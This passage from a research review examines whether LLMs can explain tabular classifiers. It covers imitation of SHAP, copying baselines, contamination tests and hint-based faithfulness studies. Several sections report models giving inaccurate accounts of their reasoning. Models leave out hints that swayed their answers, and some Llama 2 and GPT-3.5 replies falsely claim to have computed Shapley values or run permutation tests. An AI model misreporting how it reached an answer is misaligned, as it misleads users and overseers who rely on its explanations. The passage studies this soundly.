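For neural networks, which have no such coefficients, the study uses two prediction gaps:

$$\text{PGI}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x)-f(x'_{\text{top}})\bigr|\qquad \text{PGU}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x)-f(x'_{\text{rest}})\bigr|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's probability for the case, $x'_{\text{top}}$ is the case with small random changes to only the explanation's top $k$ features, and $x'_{\text{rest}}$ is the case with such changes to only the other features. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) should be large, and the gap on unimportant features (PGU) should be small.

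### What GPT-4 inferred from altered inputs

With the guided prompt, GPT-4's feature agreement for the logistic regressions was 0.88 on the blood donors, 0.76 on Recidivism (a table of criminal defendants), 0.67 on Adult and 0.65 on Credit. Random rankings scored 0.50 on the blood donors and 0.31 on Recidivism. So GPT-4 extracted information from the numbers without being told what they meant.

Kroeger and colleagues also report that GPT-4 beat SHAP, whose feature agreement on Credit was only 0.21. This comparison is unfair to SHAP because a coefficient describes how the classifier treats a feature in general, while a SHAP value also depends on how far the person's value for that feature is from typical. A correct SHAP ranking can therefore differ from a ranking by coefficients.

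The scores for the single most important feature varied much more:

| Dataset | Altered inputs | Altered inputs with guidance | Solved explanations | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 0.011 | 0.269 | 0.490 | 0.130 |
| Adult | 0.716 | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.060 |
| Credit | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.070 |
| Blood donors | 0.988 | 0.845 | 0.758 | 0.190 |

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 always identified the top feature correctly on Credit but almost never did on Recidivism, where it did far worse than random choice. Kroeger and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 choosing alphabetically when several features seemed about equally important. A fixed rule like this can do worse than chance if it repeatedly selects the wrong letter. The mistake made little difference to the other measure, the gap on unimportant features, which was 0.102 for GPT-4's choices, compared with 0.096 for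 the correct top feature and 0.113 for a random one.

Something similar may have happened in a sample reply about Adult. GPT-4 wrote that the data did not allow a ranking, then guessed D, F, G, J and K, also in alphabetical order. The order in which a prompt lists its features can evidently affect an attribution too, even though that order is unrelated to the case, the world or the dataset.

As the number of altered inputs grew, GPT-4's agreement with the coefficients fell, whereas LIME's did not. GPT-4 also gave fewer usable replies, so the researchers suggest that it handled longer prompts poorly or tended not to analyse them. Current models may not have this problem, as the newest GPT-4 in the study dates from January 2024. The decline concerns only altered inputs, so it doesn't show that adding solved explanations would do harm.

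The reviews are the only part of the study where the prompt showed what the features meant, because the features were words. In one sample, the prompt gave the sentence "It looked like a wonderful story" and listed which words the researchers had removed and whether the classifier's output changed. GPT-4 named "it", "looked" and "like" as the most important words. An answer based on general knowledge would have been "wonderful". This is only one reply, and probably a poor one, but GPT-4 seems to have based it on the listed removals.

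### Imitation and the copying baseline

Kroeger and colleagues conclude from the imitation prompt that four solved explanations are enough for GPT-4 to mimic any of the six explainers. This would mean that GPT-4 learned a method of explanation from four examples. But it could also do well on this test much more simply, by repeating the most common ranking among the examples.

The paper compares GPT-4 with a random ranking but not with this copying baseline. For the logistic regressions, we can work out how a copier would do. The gradient of the predicted probability $p$ with respect to feature $j$ is

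$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j}=p(1-p)\,\beta_j$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every feature, so the gradient method ranks the features in the same order for every case. All four examples in the prompt then show the same ranking, which is also the correct answer for the new case. A program that copied any of them would get a rank agreement of about 1. GPT-4 scored 0.996 on the blood donors, 0.990 on Recidivism, 0.896 on Credit and 0.801 on Adult, which means that it did no better than a copier on any of the four and clearly worse on two. On Credit and Adult its scores also hardly varied from case to case, as we would expect if it gave nearly the same, slightly wrong ranking each time.

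SHAP is a better test, because its rankings do change from case to case. But the study doesn't report how often GPT-4 reproduced SHAP's ranking for a given case. It compares how faithful the two sets of rankings were, and two quite different rankings can be equally faithful. For the logistic regression on Adult, GPT-4's imitations of "gradient times input" rankings even scored better than the real ones, with a gap on important features of 0.150 compared with 0.099. GPT-4 therefore can't have been reproducing that explainer accurately. It may have produced some sort of average ranking, but the results don't establish this.

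*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) still cites the paper as a sign that LLMs could serve as explainers similar to SHAP, but also describes LLMs' outputs as context-sensitive and unstable.

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that features without meaning test little more than how models handle symbols. They used real feature names, such as "Annual Income", and asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain a logistic regression and an XGBoost model of LendingClub loans. The prompt included the borrower's 24 features and the predicted chance of default. In one condition, it also included two worked examples of explanations, for the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted risk.

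The scores below are the average share of the reference's top four features that the LLM also named. Picking four features at random would give 0.17.

| LLM | Logistic regression, no examples | With two examples | XGBoost, no examples | With two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

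Without examples, the LLMs had to rely on the borrower's values and whatever they knew about lending or this dataset, which was a poor guide to either model. Claude and Gemini did worse than chance on the logistic regression. So most of GPT-4-turbo's and Claude's agreement with the logistic regression came from the examples.

It is less clear what the LLMs learned from the examples. The gains were larger for the logistic regression, and Geng and colleagues suggest that its attributions follow a more general pattern, while XGBoost's depend more on the individual borrower. Copying the examples' answers would produce the same difference, because it works best when the correct answers are similar across borrowers. In the one reference ranking the paper gives for a test borrower under the logistic regression, the top four features are the two FICO credit scores, the loan's sub-grade and annual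 income. The second example has the same four, so an LLM that copied it would have had a perfect score on that borrower. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but computing the copying baseline for all 500 borrowers would take little computation. The same check would suit any prompt that includes a solved attribution, such as the one-shot variants that Jeong and colleagues tried in *LLM-Select*.

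To show that it had learned the explainer's method, an LLM would have to beat the copier on cases where the correct ranking differs from the rankings in the examples.

### SHAP evidence in the prompt

A prompt can also include the attribution for the case in question. Geng and colleagues tried this as a separate task and told the LLMs to reproduce a ranking exactly. They found one error in 3,000 outputs, a feature name with "Months" in place of "Years". The LLMs could therefore pass on an attribution without any knowledge of the model it came from.

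Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) combined such evidence with few-shot examples in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, a paper from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML. It describes work in progress on 300 hospital patients. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open LLM, predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and gave its confidence and its top five features with their directions. The researchers compared these features with the top five SHAP features of an XGBoost model for the same patient.

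Their disagreement score is $1-\tau$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, so it runs from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for opposite ones. A feature that appears on only one list is ranked sixth on the other. Two lists with no features in common score about 1.7 if $\tau$ has the usual correction for ties.

| Prompt contains | Accuracy | Disagreement score | Same top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
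| Patient's data only | 49.0% | 1.54 | 2.3% |
| Data and four solved cases | 68.3% | 1.40 | 1.0% |
| Data and SHAP evidence | 52.0% | 0.88 | 37.7% |
| Data, solved cases and SHAP evidence | 75.3% | 0.38 | 82.0% |

XGBoost itself was right about 82.3% of these patients.

Most of the fall in disagreement follows almost automatically from the setup. The SHAP evidence listed XGBoost's top five features for that patient, with scores and directions, and the disagreement score compares Qwen's answer with those same five. An LLM that copied the list would score 0. The score of 0.38 therefore measures how closely Qwen followed the list and is little evidence of how it made its prediction.

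The natural reply to this objection is that accuracy rose, and copying a list of features would not by itself improve a diagnosis. When SHAP evidence was the only addition, accuracy rose by just three points. Dasula and colleagues call this "shallow adoption" because Qwen repeated XGBoost's reasons but barely changed its own predictions. When the prompt already contained the solved cases, adding the evidence raised accuracy by seven points, or about 21 patients, so Qwen was making some use of the evidence beyond repeating it.

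But Qwen may have been using the SHAP values to read off XGBoost's answer. SHAP values have signs, and if the largest ones mostly point towards kidney injury, XGBoost probably predicted kidney injury. The researchers acknowledge this risk of leakage, but reply that Qwen matched XGBoost's top feature only 82% of the time and remained less accurate, which suggests that it was not simply copying. But imperfect copying would produce the same results. A better check would be to compare Qwen with a simple rule that adds up the five signed SHAP values and predicts injury if the total is positive. If the rule did as well as Qwen, the seven-point difference would not be evidence of clinical reasoning.

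In the two middle rows of the table, solved cases greatly improved the predictions but hardly changed the stated features, while SHAP evidence changed the stated features but hardly improved the predictions. Qwen's stated attributions and its predictions apparently depended on different parts of the prompt. Its stated confidence averaged 0.86 without solved cases and 0.94 with them, and SHAP evidence made almost no difference to it.

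### Examples with random labels

With only the patient's data, Qwen did not correctly identify any cases of kidney injury, and it seems to have predicted "no injury" for every patient. It did better with four solved cases in the prompt, two from each class, but these might have helped just by showing that both answers occur.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels of the prompt examples with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

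Later studies limited this conclusion. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that the importance of correct labels varies considerably with the task and the set-up. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels. Small models largely ignored the reversal and answered from prior knowledge, but large ones could follow it. So when examples improve a model's accuracy, we can't assume that it has learned a rule from them or that it has ignored their labels.

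The same control would work for attributions. Geng and colleagues propose giving an LLM a shuffled ranking along with the raw feature values, to see whether it follows the ranking or overrides it.

### Planted cues

An experimenter can also plant an irrelevant cue and see whether the model's explanation mentions it. If the cue changes the model's answer, an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete, and we can tell this without estimating any SHAP values.

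Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 became more likely to answer (A), and their written reasoning justified the answer without mentioning the pattern. In another version, the user suggested an answer. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks.

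The positional pattern seems to have little effect on newer models, at least on questions they can answer without it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro three medical examples whose answer was always B, followed by one of 100 exam questions. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1 or 2% of the time. None of their explanations mentioned position, but this is not a sign of unfaithfulness, because the pattern had almost no effect on their answers.

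The position of the correct answers in the examples matters much more when a model has no other basis for choosing. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four meaningless options, and marked one option as correct at random. Guessing would give 25%. They tested 13 open models with five examples in the prompt, and put the "correct" option in the same position in the examples and the question. Some models then scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS's outputs explicitly mentioned the answers in the examples, while Qwen3-8B used the pattern without mentioning it in its outputs. Scores fell sharply when the researchers replaced the option letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the answer.

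Together with the medical result, this tentatively suggests that models rely more on examples when they lack knowledge of the subject, though the two studies used different models. If the pattern holds, results with meaningless features, like those of Kroeger and colleagues, may overstate how much a model would rely on examples when given a familiar table.

More recent tests mostly use explicit hints. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

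*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and found higher rates, from 40% to 90%, with DeepSeek-R1 at 75%. The increase doesn't show that models have become more honest, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed since the earlier test.

The choice of judge alone can change how often models are found to acknowledge a hint. When one of the hints, a supposed expert's opinion, swayed a model, a method that first searched for telltale phrases counted 97% of the reasoning texts as acknowledging it. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning actually depended on the hint, counted 54%. Any single percentage for faithfulness is therefore hard to interpret without the scoring rule.

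Which text the judge reads also matters. By a rough keyword count, the models in Young's study mentioned the hint in about 88% of their reasoning texts but only 29% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A list of important features usually appears in the final answer, where omissions were more common. Afolabi and colleagues also found many omissions in explanations. The three models they tested followed an explicit wrong hint 74 to 85% of the time, but Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

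Researchers have since tightened the scoring. *CRoS* (2026) counts only questions that a model answers correctly without the hint but for which it gives the hinted wrong answer when the hint is added. It also uses open-ended questions, so that the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. This matters because, as *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) explains, a model that would have given the same answer anyway would misdescribe its reasoning by crediting the hint. More frequent mentions of the hint therefore do not always mean more faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can also be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. A model might be drawn to an option by a hint and then find real grounds for it. Its stated reasons would be incomplete, but they could still have contributed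 to the answer.

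## Importance scores given from feature names alone

When a prompt contains only a prediction task and a list of feature names, a model can only rank the features sensibly by using knowledge it already has, as GPT-4 did for the Adult dataset. This is the clearest case in the field of a model relying on such knowledge, but the experimenter still has to distinguish knowledge of the world from familiarity with a particular dataset.

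Some studies presented as using only feature names also give the model other information. In *LLM-FS*, Gill, Haneef K and Madhu Kumar (2026) set out to select features for malware detection from feature names and a task description, but their prompts also include each feature's average among malicious files and among harmless ones. A model could rank the features by the difference between these averages, which requires no knowledge of malware.

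### GPT-4 against methods that see the data

Jeong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2024 and revised their paper in 2025. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, all now several generations old, and asked about importance in three ways. In LLM-Score, the model gives each feature a score from 0 to 1, one feature at a time. In LLM-Rank, it ranks the whole list. In LLM-Seq, it picks features one by one, and after each pick the researchers train a predictor on the features chosen so far and add its performance to the prompt. The model therefore gets some feedback from the data in LLM-Seq, and only LLM-Score and LLM-Rank withhold the data entirely.

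There is no true ranking to check the LLMs' scores against, so the researchers tested whether the scores were useful for selecting features. They kept the top 10% of features, then 20%, and so on up to all of them. For each selection, they trained a simple regression model and measured how well it predicted rows it had not seen. They compared the LLMs with ten established methods that analyse the training data, and with random selection, on 14 small datasets.

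One of the ten was LASSO, a regression method that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero. Jeong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 rivals it without access to any rows of data. Over the full range of selection sizes, GPT-4's LLM-Score beat random choice on all 14 datasets. It beat LASSO on only three, though many of its losses were small. All three were classification tasks, and LASSO won on all seven regression tasks.

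The researchers also compared the scores with six standard measures of importance, including SHAP values from an XGBoost model. Larger LLMs generally produced scores with higher rank correlations to these measures, but the scores did not consistently match any one measure. This makes it hard to say what a score of 0.7 means, except that the feature is probably relevant.

Adding one example to the prompt, such as a score of 0.9 for blood pressure, did not consistently improve results, even when the example included written reasoning. We would expect this if the scores come from stored knowledge. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers deliberately chose examples whose relevance was obvious, which gave the models little new information.

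Some models gave plainly false replies when asked how they had scored the number of times a patient had been pregnant as a predictor of diabetes. Two Llama 2 models wrote that their scores were Shapley values. The smallest Llama 2 model described shuffling the column 1,000 times and running an XGBoost model on the result. GPT-3.5 added up the components of its score to 0.7, then rescaled the total to match the 0.6 it had already given. The models had no data to calculate with, so these accounts can be rejected without comparing the scores to measured attributions. The scores could still be useful, because a false account of how an attribution was produced doesn't show that the attribution is wrong.

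### Controls for contamination

Many of the 14 datasets are old and public, so GPT-4 could have learned from tutorials which features are important. Jeong and colleagues therefore included four datasets from 2023, after the training cutoffs of all five models (September 2021 for the GPT models and September 2022 for Llama 2). The table gives average performance over the range of selection sizes.

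| Dataset and target | GPT-4, names only | LASSO | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian cars: price above $30,000 (AUC, higher is better) | 0.887 | 0.914 | 0.786 |
| YouTube: over 20 million subscribers (AUC, higher is better) | 0.847 | 0.826 | 0.695 |
| NBA: points per game (error, lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1.18 |
| New York rideshare: driver's pay (error, lower is better) | 1.98 | 1.62 | 3.16 |

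GPT-4 clearly beat random choice on all four tasks. Its result on the basketball task is less impressive than it looks, because LASSO's tiny error implies that the other columns nearly determine the answer. Anyone who knows how basketball scoring works could probably choose the right ones.

For a second control, the researchers built three new tables from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records that only people with special credentials can access. The tables cover 38,976 intensive-care patients and about 3,000 features, and are used to predict chronic kidney disease, chronic lung disease and heart failure. With 30% of the features, GPT-4's selections did about as well as those of one method that had analysed the records, and much better than those of a second such method or a random selection.

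These results suggest that GPT-4 used world knowledge that applies to any table on the same subject, for instance that creatinine in the blood reflects how well the kidneys work. If it had depended on familiarity with each dataset, its rankings should have been close to random on the tables that did not exist when its training ended, because its training data can't have included tutorials about them.

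But the controls don't rule out several other ways a model could have learned which features matter. It could have learned from a related dataset. Jeong and colleagues also got strong results on a large table of Californians from a 2018 census survey, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. The task in Adult is the same, so a model that had learned the findings on Adult could reuse them. A model could also have learned from published research on the same subject. Medical papers report which measurements predict heart failure, and some may use records from the same hospital.

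A recent publication date also doesn't guarantee that a dataset's facts are new to the model. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) audited LLM forecasts about cancer trials and grouped the trials by when their results appeared. Even the newest group was not unseen, because its trials had reached their main completion date before Claude's training cutoff. Similarly, a YouTube table from 2023 describes many channels that were already famous in 2021. Such old facts matter less for importance scores than for predictions about individual channels.

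Newer work controls more tightly for memorisation. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked LLMs for regression coefficients, which give the direction and size of each feature's effect, and used them as a starting point for models with very little data. One of their datasets contains 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026, after the cutoff of the LLM they used, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With only 20 sales to learn from, the LLM's coefficients reduced prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best conventional starting point. Zou and Liu point out that using sales from after the cutoff rules out memorised rows but not recall of stable historical relationships, such as the tendency of larger homes to cost more.

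The study's strongest control uses three problems created for it, on pressure loss in a pipe, the settling of particles in a fluid and a firm's costs. The prompt described the setting and the range of each variable but left out the formula, and the correct coefficients do not appear in any text. The LLM's coefficients correlated with the correct ones at 0.93 to 0.99. It gave every relevant variable the right sign and every irrelevant one a coefficient of exactly zero, though the sizes of the other coefficients were often inaccurate. The formulas are in textbooks, so the LLM was still drawing on its training, but it was using world knowledge rather than familiarity with a dataset.

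This evidence does not show which source a model uses on Adult or Titanic. A model may be able to work out a good ranking from general knowledge and still repeat a familiar one when it recognises the table. Testing this would require comparing the same models' rankings on seen and unseen tables, as Bordt and colleagues did for predictions.

Asking a second model is also a weak check. Zou and Liu found that the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correlated at 0.89 to 0.99. Much of the shared error arose because both models tended to report a feature's effect on its own, whereas a regression coefficient describes its effect with the other features held fixed. For example, the number of rooms predicts a home's price quite well, but adds much less once the floor area is known.

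### Anonymised and shuffled names

If the benefit comes from what the feature names mean, replacing them with meaningless labels should remove it. When Jeong and colleagues used labels such as "feature_1", GPT-4's selections became worse than random on 11 of the 14 datasets. AlMarri and colleagues proposed the same change for their financial tables.

Anonymising does not separate the two kinds of latent knowledge, though, because a name such as "capital gain" evokes general facts about wealth and may also evoke the Adult dataset. *From Prompts to Trees* makes the related point that masking names cannot by itself prove the absence of memorisation, because it also changes the meaning available to the model. An anonymised prompt may also lead a model to give a default answer instead of attempting the task. Without names, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same neutral default every time in Zou and Liu's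 study.

Shuffling the names avoids this last problem because the prompt keeps the same meaningful words but puts each on the wrong column. Unlike anonymising, which tests whether the model does worse without meaningful names, shuffling tests whether it follows misleading ones. If a model ranks "floor area" highly when that heading sits above the year of sale, it is relying on the heading.

In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) used both controls with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They masked the dataset and target names in every condition so that the model could not rely on what it knew about a dataset such as Adult. Other studies encourage the model to use such knowledge. For example, the ranking prompt in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (Li, Xu and Li, 2025) names the dataset and asks for the model's general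 understanding of it.

Memar and colleagues also gave each anonymised and shuffled selection the same number of features as the corresponding original. Changing the names can change how many features a model selects, and a larger selection often predicts better whatever it contains. In their main comparison, keeping every feature gave the best average rank of all ten methods. If Qwen had chosen ten features with real names and five without, the real names might have seemed helpful only because the selection was larger.

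The researchers trained an XGBoost model on each selection and measured its performance. R-squared is the share of the variation in the target that a model explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The shuffled figures below are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| | Original names | Anonymised | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, mean R-squared | 0.556 | 0.359 | 0.395 |
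| Classification, mean AUC | 0.775 | 0.759 | 0.767 |

Meaningful names added 0.196 to the mean R-squared compared with anonymised names, and 0.161 compared with shuffled ones. In classification they added only 0.016 and 0.008 to the AUC.

The regression results varied widely between datasets. On a table about Parkinson's disease, R-squared rose from 0.296 with anonymised names to 0.712 with real ones, which accounts for about 70% of the average gain. On Ames Housing, a table of house sales, anonymising the names lowered R-squared by just 0.03, but shuffling them lowered it from 0.886 to 0.542. The Ames selections made with original and shuffled names shared about a third of their names and none of their actual columns, so the model was following the headings. On the other two regression tables taken together, shuffling the names lowered R-squared less than anonymising them. With only four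 answers per condition for each dataset, some of these differences may be due to chance.

Masking the target may also have made the names look less useful than they are, because a model needs to know that the target is, say, income before it can use world knowledge to judge which features predict it. In the main comparison, where the prompt described the dataset and task, Qwen's selections had a mean AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.775 for the original names under masking. This gap is larger than the effect of the feature names themselves, but it is only suggestive because the researchers did not match the size of the selections between the two experiments.

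The masking was also incomplete because it left the feature names, and Adult's are distinctive enough that a model might recognise the table from them. The prompts also included summary statistics such as each column's average and range, so this is not strictly a test of names alone. These statistics did not involve the target and were the same in all three conditions, so they can't explain the differences between them. More importantly, the experiment covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and six datasets.

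Larger models show a similar pattern in a different task. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, predict numbers from five solved examples. Compared with no names, correct variable names raised the median R-squared over 20 scientific datasets by 0.343. Shuffled names raised it by only 0.046, and names from an unrelated field lowered it by 0.063. The models also outperformed conventional methods on the six datasets that postdate all five models' cutoffs. The study measures predictions, not rankings, but it suggests that names help mainly when they are attached to the right values.

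### When the true ranking contradicts common sense

On most of these tables, the important features are the ones people would expect, so a model would give the same answer from world knowledge as from familiarity with the dataset. A table with a surprising ranking could help show which one the model used. In an invented example, a lender publishes its loan records with three yes-or-no columns, and 10% of borrowers default.

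| Column | Default rate if yes | Default rate if no | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment before | 11% | 9% | 2 points |
| Has a steady job | 8% | 13% | 5 points |
| Applied by phone | 22% | 6% | 16 points |

For this lender, applying by phone matters most, a steady job comes second and missed payments come last, which is the reverse of the order common sense would suggest. The phone desk skips the usual checks, and the lender asks anyone who has missed a payment for a guarantor, which removes most of the extra risk. Suppose several tutorials discuss this result. The next table shows which feature would rank first if each source alone determined the answer.

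| The prompt contains | Solved examples | World knowledge | Dataset familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | No basis for a ranking | Missed payments | Applied by phone |
| Names and 200 solved loans | Applied by phone | Missed payments | Applied by phone |
| The same loans, with the headings for job and phone exchanged | Steady job | Missed payments | Applied by phone |
| The same loans, with letters as headings | The letter above the phone column | No basis for a ranking | No basis, unless the model recognises the values |

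Computation on a single case has no separate column, because the model cannot work out from one borrower's answers how much each answer should count. It has to get those weights from the examples or from latent knowledge.

If the prompt gives only feature names, an answer of "applied by phone" would be strong evidence of familiarity with the dataset, since hardly anyone would guess it. If the prompt also includes loans with their outcomes, the same answer could come from those examples. Swapping two column headings again separates reasoning, prompt examples and familiarity. For Adult, every source that gives any basis for a ranking in the first two rows would probably favour education and marital status, so we learn very little by asking for one.

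Real models combine these sources, and Ma and colleagues measured how. They used formulas in which two inputs play different roles, such as the depth and width of a beam, and gave the models examples that contradicted the names. Their score runs from +1, where predictions follow the names, to −1, where they follow the contradicting examples. After five such examples, the median score was −0.86 without meaningful names but only −0.24 with them. The names strongly influenced Gemini 3 Flash's predictions but had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2's. With 20 contradicting examples, the influence of the names fell towards zero. So in the loan example, a model might well keep ranking missed payments first after a few contradicting loans and change its answer after many more.

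Describing an exception in words may not be enough to change a model's prediction. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) reports a test in which an LLM had to imagine a world where powerful engines tend to explode, so drivers of powerful cars accelerate slowly. In that world, cars with more horsepower should take longer to reach 100 km/h. The model still predicted the usual negative correlation between horsepower and time, even though its explanation noted that these drivers would accelerate more slowly. It may have relied on ordinary knowledge about cars, or it may have failed to infer that slower acceleration means a longer time.

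Mismatches of this kind also occur in existing tables. Zou and Liu tried their method on 18 further problems. The LLM's coefficients clearly improved predictions on six and made them worse by 9 to 57% on four. Two of those four were synthetic tables whose descriptions did not match how the data had been generated. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, criticise LLM-Select for using importance scores without checking them against data. Their method trains some models with the LLM's scores and some without, and weights each by how well it predicts held-out rows. This protects the predictions from a misleading ranking, but it doesn't show whether a good ranking came from world knowledge or from familiarity with the dataset.

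## Tests of whether a model knows a dataset

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers usually test whether a model is familiar with a dataset such as Adult by prompting the model and checking what it can recite or recognise.

### Reciting the table

Well-known tables mostly circulate as CSV files, which are plain text with one row per line and commas between the values. Copies of a file usually keep the rows in the same order, so a model can memorise it like any other text. Bordt and colleagues built four tests on this:

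- Header test: the prompt contains the column names and the first few rows, and breaks off partway through a row. The model has to continue the file, and passes if it gets at least the next row right.
- Row completion test: the prompt contains several consecutive rows from a random place in the file, and the model has to write the next row exactly.
- Feature completion test: the prompt contains a random row with one value missing. The missing value comes from a column with few repeats, such as passengers' names or a measurement with many decimals.
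- First token test: the prompt is the same as for row completion, but only the first token of the next row counts. The researchers compare the model's accuracy with that of simple statistical predictors, such as always choosing the most common first token.

The table gives their 2024 results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six tables that were public before 2021.

| Dataset | Rows completed, GPT-3.5 | Rows completed, GPT-4 | Unique values completed, GPT-3.5 | Unique values completed, GPT-4 |
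|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 238 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Iris | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | no suitable column | no suitable column |
| Wine | 16 of 164 | 84 of 164 | 77 of 178 | 131 of 178 |
| Diabetes | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 | 237 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
| Adult | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| California Housing | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |

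Both models passed the header test on all six datasets. GPT-4 could write out the whole Iris file from its first few rows. The researchers found no sign of memorisation on five tables that were not freely available online before 2022.

The first token test is most informative on Adult, because the rows of that file are in random order. A model that has never seen the file can't do better than always giving the most common first token, which is right 26% of the time. GPT-4 was right 27% of the time. On Iris it scored 96%, while the best statistical predictor scored 50%.

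A raw count of correctly completed rows can mislead. In one run, GPT-4 completed a row of FICO's credit table, but the row was one of many duplicates that contain only the number −9. Iris also has many near-duplicate rows, so a few correct completions could be luck. In Diabetes, where the measurements are partly random, even a few correct rows would be strong evidence that the model knows the dataset. Bordt and colleagues therefore judged each result by hand, considering how predictable the table was.

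With that precaution, a pass is very strong evidence that the model knows the dataset. The missing value in Diabetes was a family history score with three decimals, and GPT-4 got it right 243 times out of 250. A model could not use medical knowledge alone to choose 0.187 over 0.191.

Failing a test is much weaker evidence than passing one. The model may have memorised the rows but need a different prompt to produce them. More importantly for feature attributions, it may have learned the patterns in a table without memorising its rows. To check for learned patterns, Bordt and colleagues had the models generate new rows for a named dataset, then compared the correlations between columns with those in the real table. On Adult, both models reproduced the correlations reasonably well despite completing none of the 250 rows. On the FICO table, they reproduced the column names but not the correlations.

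That check is less conclusive than recitation because a model could get many of Adult's correlations right from world knowledge, but not a census weight.

### Multiple-choice questions

Silvestri and colleagues consider recitation too coarse a measure of contamination. When they ran the row completion test on Iris with open models, Qwen-32B (32 billion parameters) completed 182 of 250 rows and Llama-8B (8 billion) completed 5. The test has no rule for deciding whether 5 is enough to indicate contamination. On Titanic, none of their six models completed more than 12 of 250 rows.

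Their own framework, first published in October 2025 and later revised, uses multiple-choice questions with five options. They select rows with unusual combinations of values, which are harder to guess from general patterns, and use them to make 200 questions of each of two kinds. A completion question hides about a fifth of a row's columns, never the target, and offers five sets of values to fill the gaps. An existence question shows five complete rows, only one of which is in the table. The model reasons step by step and then gives the number of its answer.

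The researchers ask the same questions about four versions of each table:

- The real version is the original.
- The "like" version redraws each column separately from its own values. Each age stays about as common as before, but ages no longer go with the right occupations.
- The swapped version exchanges the values within each column according to a fixed rule. Every "Bachelors" might become "11th grade", and high numbers become low. In a column of ages from 17 to 90, for example, 30 becomes 77.
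- The obfuscated version replaces the column names and categories with codes such as "f4" and "c14", and the prompt no longer names the dataset. Numerical values stay as they were.

Three simple guessers provide baselines. One picks an answer at random. The other two know how common each value is in the real table, and score an option $o$ by

$$S(o)=\sum_{(c,v)\in o}\log p(v\mid c)$$

where $p(v\mid c)$ is roughly the share of rows with value $v$ in column $c$. The deterministic baseline always picks the option with the highest score, and the stochastic baseline picks at random but favours options with high scores. Neither uses any information about how columns relate to one another.

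To compare a model with a baseline, the researchers use McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that one of them gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose a model and the random guesser answer 200 questions as follows:

| | Guesser right | Guesser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 20 | 60 |
| **Model wrong** | 30 | 90 |

The model scores 40% and the guesser 25%. On 90 questions exactly one of them is right, and on 60 of those it is the model. If they were equally good, each of the 90 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 60 or more heads would be about 0.001. This one-sided p-value is below the framework's threshold of 0.01, so the model has beaten the guesser. If it does this on the real version of a table, the framework counts the table as contaminated for that model.

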